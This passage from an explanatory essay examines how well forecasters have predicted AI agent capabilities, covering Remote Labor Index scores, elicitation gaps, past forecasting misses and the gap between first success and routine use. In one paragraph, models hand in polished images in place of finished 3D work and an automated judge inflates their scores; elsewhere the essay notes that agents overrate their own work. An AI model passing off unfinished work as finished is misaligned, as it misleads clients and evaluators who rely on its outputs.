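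A forecaster who saw only the first result could not have known this. If they had treated 2.5 points as roughly a year's progress, they would have expected about 5% by the autumn of 2026. If they had assumed that the score would double every three months, they would have been nearly right, but they could not have justified that assumption from the index, which had only one set of scores. The assumption no longer works, because two more doublings would take the rate above 100%.

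Part of the rise came from the agents' setup rather than from better models. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety used the strongest commercial scaffold for each model family and added a tool for operating graphical programs. Agents had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful GPU when they needed one. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and sent it back until it met the reviewer's standards or the budget ran out. The center says this review loop helped because agents tend to overrate their own work.

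The center doesn't give a score for an older model in the new setup, so nobody can say exactly how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the setup. The best earlier score was 4.17%, for Opus 4.6 in a different scaffold. Even if the setup accounts for the whole rise from 4.17% to Opus 4.8's 8.3%, Fable 5 still did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 in much the same conditions, though its budget was $150 per project instead of $50, mainly because its tokens cost more. The model therefore probably explains much of the July increase, and better elicitation explains an unknown part of the rest.

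The index also shows how an automated grader can mislead a forecaster in the other direction. The center built a judge from a leading agent and tuned it until its scores for older models matched people's. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, two to three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. Catching this required opening the 3D file, which the judge did not reliably do. A trend based on the judge's scores would have shown the newest models improving much faster than they were.

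Hinchcliffe warns against reading 41.3% as the share of jobs that AI can do. The projects are a selected sample of remote freelance work, each with a written brief and a finished product, whereas much of an ordinary job is finding out what needs to be done.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in similar ways before there were agents. In 2021, a contest organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict AI performance on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the actual score was 50.3%. The forecasters had expected the score to nearly double in a year, so they foresaw progress but underestimated its rate.

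Forecasting contests between people and machines have followed a similar course. In spring 2025, a team of the ten best bots trailed ten professional forecasters by 20 points per question in a comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. AI systems also took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup that September. These contests suit machines fairly well, since every question eventually has a definite answer and a bot can be scored on hundreds of them.

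Models have also improved quickly at video games, the setting of the Pokémon failures. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games. The result is for the base difficulty, so it doesn't show how models would do at harder settings.

The record is less clear for whole jobs. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested whether AI could take over Ho's work. Hong and colleagues recount that it failed every task, and that Ho predicted this would no longer be true by the end of the decade. The best models have since scored 65% on a larger set of Epoch's tasks, so the complete failure did not last, but Hong found that even the newest models fell short of the standard for an employee. Both results fit Ho's forecast, which leaves several years for models to close the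 remaining gap.

Some failures have also lasted. Epoch AI tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a long board game repeatedly. According to its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), the models play reasonably well from the start but have improved little or not at all with practice. A forecast made in August that models would keep failing to learn this way would so far be correct.

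Forecasts based on impressive results have gone wrong in the opposite direction from those based on failures. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The systems he had in mind were very good at recognising images, but reading images is only part of a radiologist's work, and hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021. Hinton treated success at one task as if it were close to success at the whole job.

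Greenblatt describes a smaller error of this kind. Early in 2025 there were fairly good arguments that more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, which might have taken METR's time horizon to eight hours by August. METR's estimates did not pass that level until Opus 4.6, released the following February, about half a year later than in the fast scenario. Greenblatt had treated that scenario as a serious possibility, which is a milder mistake than predicting a definite date.

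The Berkeley benchmark was designed to test a much bolder forecast. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) quotes Yiyou Sun, one of the benchmark's authors, as saying predictions were "everywhere" that agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. In July, the best agent completed 26.2% of the tasks. The current version of the paper lists 24.0% for the same model and scaffold, and their score on the hardest tier has fallen from 8.6% to zero.

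Those results and Hong's finding count against the 2026 end of the prediction. The results are weaker evidence about 2027, because the newest model in the table is Fable 5, whose successor scored more than twice as high on the Remote Labor Index five months later. The two benchmarks also rank the models they share differently. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam but less than half as high on the Remote Labor Index, so a forecast of "when agents can do jobs" depends a good deal on which benchmark's sample of work the forecaster picks.

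The forecasts that held up best started from a trend. In an informal poll, METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. Kinniment and colleagues report 27 hours, which is between the two, but the tasks had changed, so this is a loose check. METR staff were predicting their own measure, on the kind of task where the trend is clearest, so their success doesn't mean that anyone can predict as accurately when AI will be a good researcher or shopkeeper.

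These cases don't give a reliable error rate, because people remember the forecasts that look foolish afterwards, and a vague claim that something is "a long way off" has no date at which it can be checked. Progress has also been unusually fast since 2021, which makes pessimists look worse than they would in a slower period. The cases do suggest that a low score has been a poor guide to the following year's results where there was a clear target and a way to check the outcome.

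### Three views from November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, used to make a careful version of the argument from failure. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argued mainly that models don't learn on the job as an employee does. He gave even odds that an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing up missing invoices, by 2028, and even odds that one could learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

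In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

This reasoning also has a gap. Proofs can be checked, but most fields have many questions whose answers can't be, and METR published its results on judgement a week later. Patel's forecast requires either that skill at checkable problems carries over to the others, or that AIs that match the best human AI researchers will find a way to make it carry over. The second is more plausible than it was a year ago, but it makes the forecast for every other field depend on the forecast for AI research.

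Ege Erdil, also a researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) that yields systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. The two forecasts are partly compatible, because an AI could match the best experts in 2030 and still leave a lot of work to people for years. But the difference is too large to come from definitions alone, and no plausible elicitation gap explains it, since ten years is more than 33 doublings at METR's current pace.

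In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will do more to set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Except for what they say about open-ended work, their account of AI's effects is compatible with Patel's dates for what AI will be able to do.

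In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 review of gains without retraining, responds to METR's study of AI research at Anthropic. Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Davidson had studied hidden capability for years, yet AI was already much better at AI research than Davidson had realised. Someone who reads about a few public failures could probably underestimate AI too.

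### First success and routine use

Many disagreements about forecast dates come from confusing the first time an agent does a task with the point at which people routinely rely on agents to do it. A choir secretary could read that an agent has booked a rehearsal room and still be right to wait another two years before handing over the bookings.

A forecast of first success is about maximal performance, so it should allow for the best available model, a scaffold that suits it, a large budget and many attempts, only one of which has to work. A failure with a weak setup is poor evidence for such a forecast, so adding $d\log_2 g$ months makes sense here. Safety planners usually need this kind of date, and so does a mathematician waiting for a proof.

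A forecast of routine use is about typical performance. The agent has to succeed nearly every time, in the setup ordinary customers have, at a price they will pay after counting the time they spend checking its work. A failure with an ordinary scaffold may therefore be the right evidence for this kind of forecast. Correcting for better elicitation would make the predicted date too early, except to the extent that customers will actually get the better setup.

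The time between the two events can be long. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that a model with horizon $H$ succeeds at a task of length $T$ with probability

$$p=\frac{H}{H+T}.$$

This gives a 50% chance of success when the horizon equals the task's length, as the definition requires, and the odds of success double whenever the horizon doubles. An agent has a 1% chance when its horizon is 1/99 of the task's length and a 90% chance when its horizon is nine times that length. Going from 1% to 90% takes $\log_2(99\times 9)\approx 9.8$ doublings, or about three years at METR's pace. Reaching 99% takes another year.

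On these assumptions, a forecast that mistakes a first lucky success for routine reliability is off by three or four years, compared with about seven months for a fourfold elicitation gap. The curve is invented, and a steeper one would shorten the time between first success and routine reliability. But Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had risen more slowly than accuracy, so real agents may not become reliable any faster than this curve implies.

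Cost also separates a first success from routine use. Epoch AI points out that a capability that uses an impractical number of tokens today may soon become practical, because prices fall and developers train later models to do the same thing more cheaply. Fable 5.2, for instance, costs less than the model it replaced and generates text up to 30% faster, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An expensive first success is therefore often a useful early sign of routine use, though it doesn't show when that use will begin.

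The Remote Labor Index falls between the two. Its agents have generous budgets and a critic that most customers would have to set up themselves, so the test comes close to measuring maximal performance. But its score counts how many projects come out well, not just whether any do. A client who hires Fable 5.2 because of its 41.3% score still has a slightly less than even chance of success on each project, and must be able to tell a finished 3D model from an attractive image of one.

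Routine use has arrived more slowly than benchmark scores might suggest. Epoch AI found in its polling that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, and it expects fast and reliable computer use to bring the next large rise in adoption. Sun and colleagues think the gap between scores and economic effects is largely a measurement problem, because most benchmarks don't resemble real work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect a delay even with perfect benchmarks, since companies have to reorganise work, decide who is responsible for mistakes and learn which jobs to hand over.

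The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If poor measurement is the main reason, use should rise soon after agents start passing realistic tests such as the Remote Labor Index. If organisations are the main reason, scores could reach 80% or 90% while most clients keep hiring people. In that case, a forecaster would learn more from how quickly firms adopted earlier tools than from another failed demonstration.
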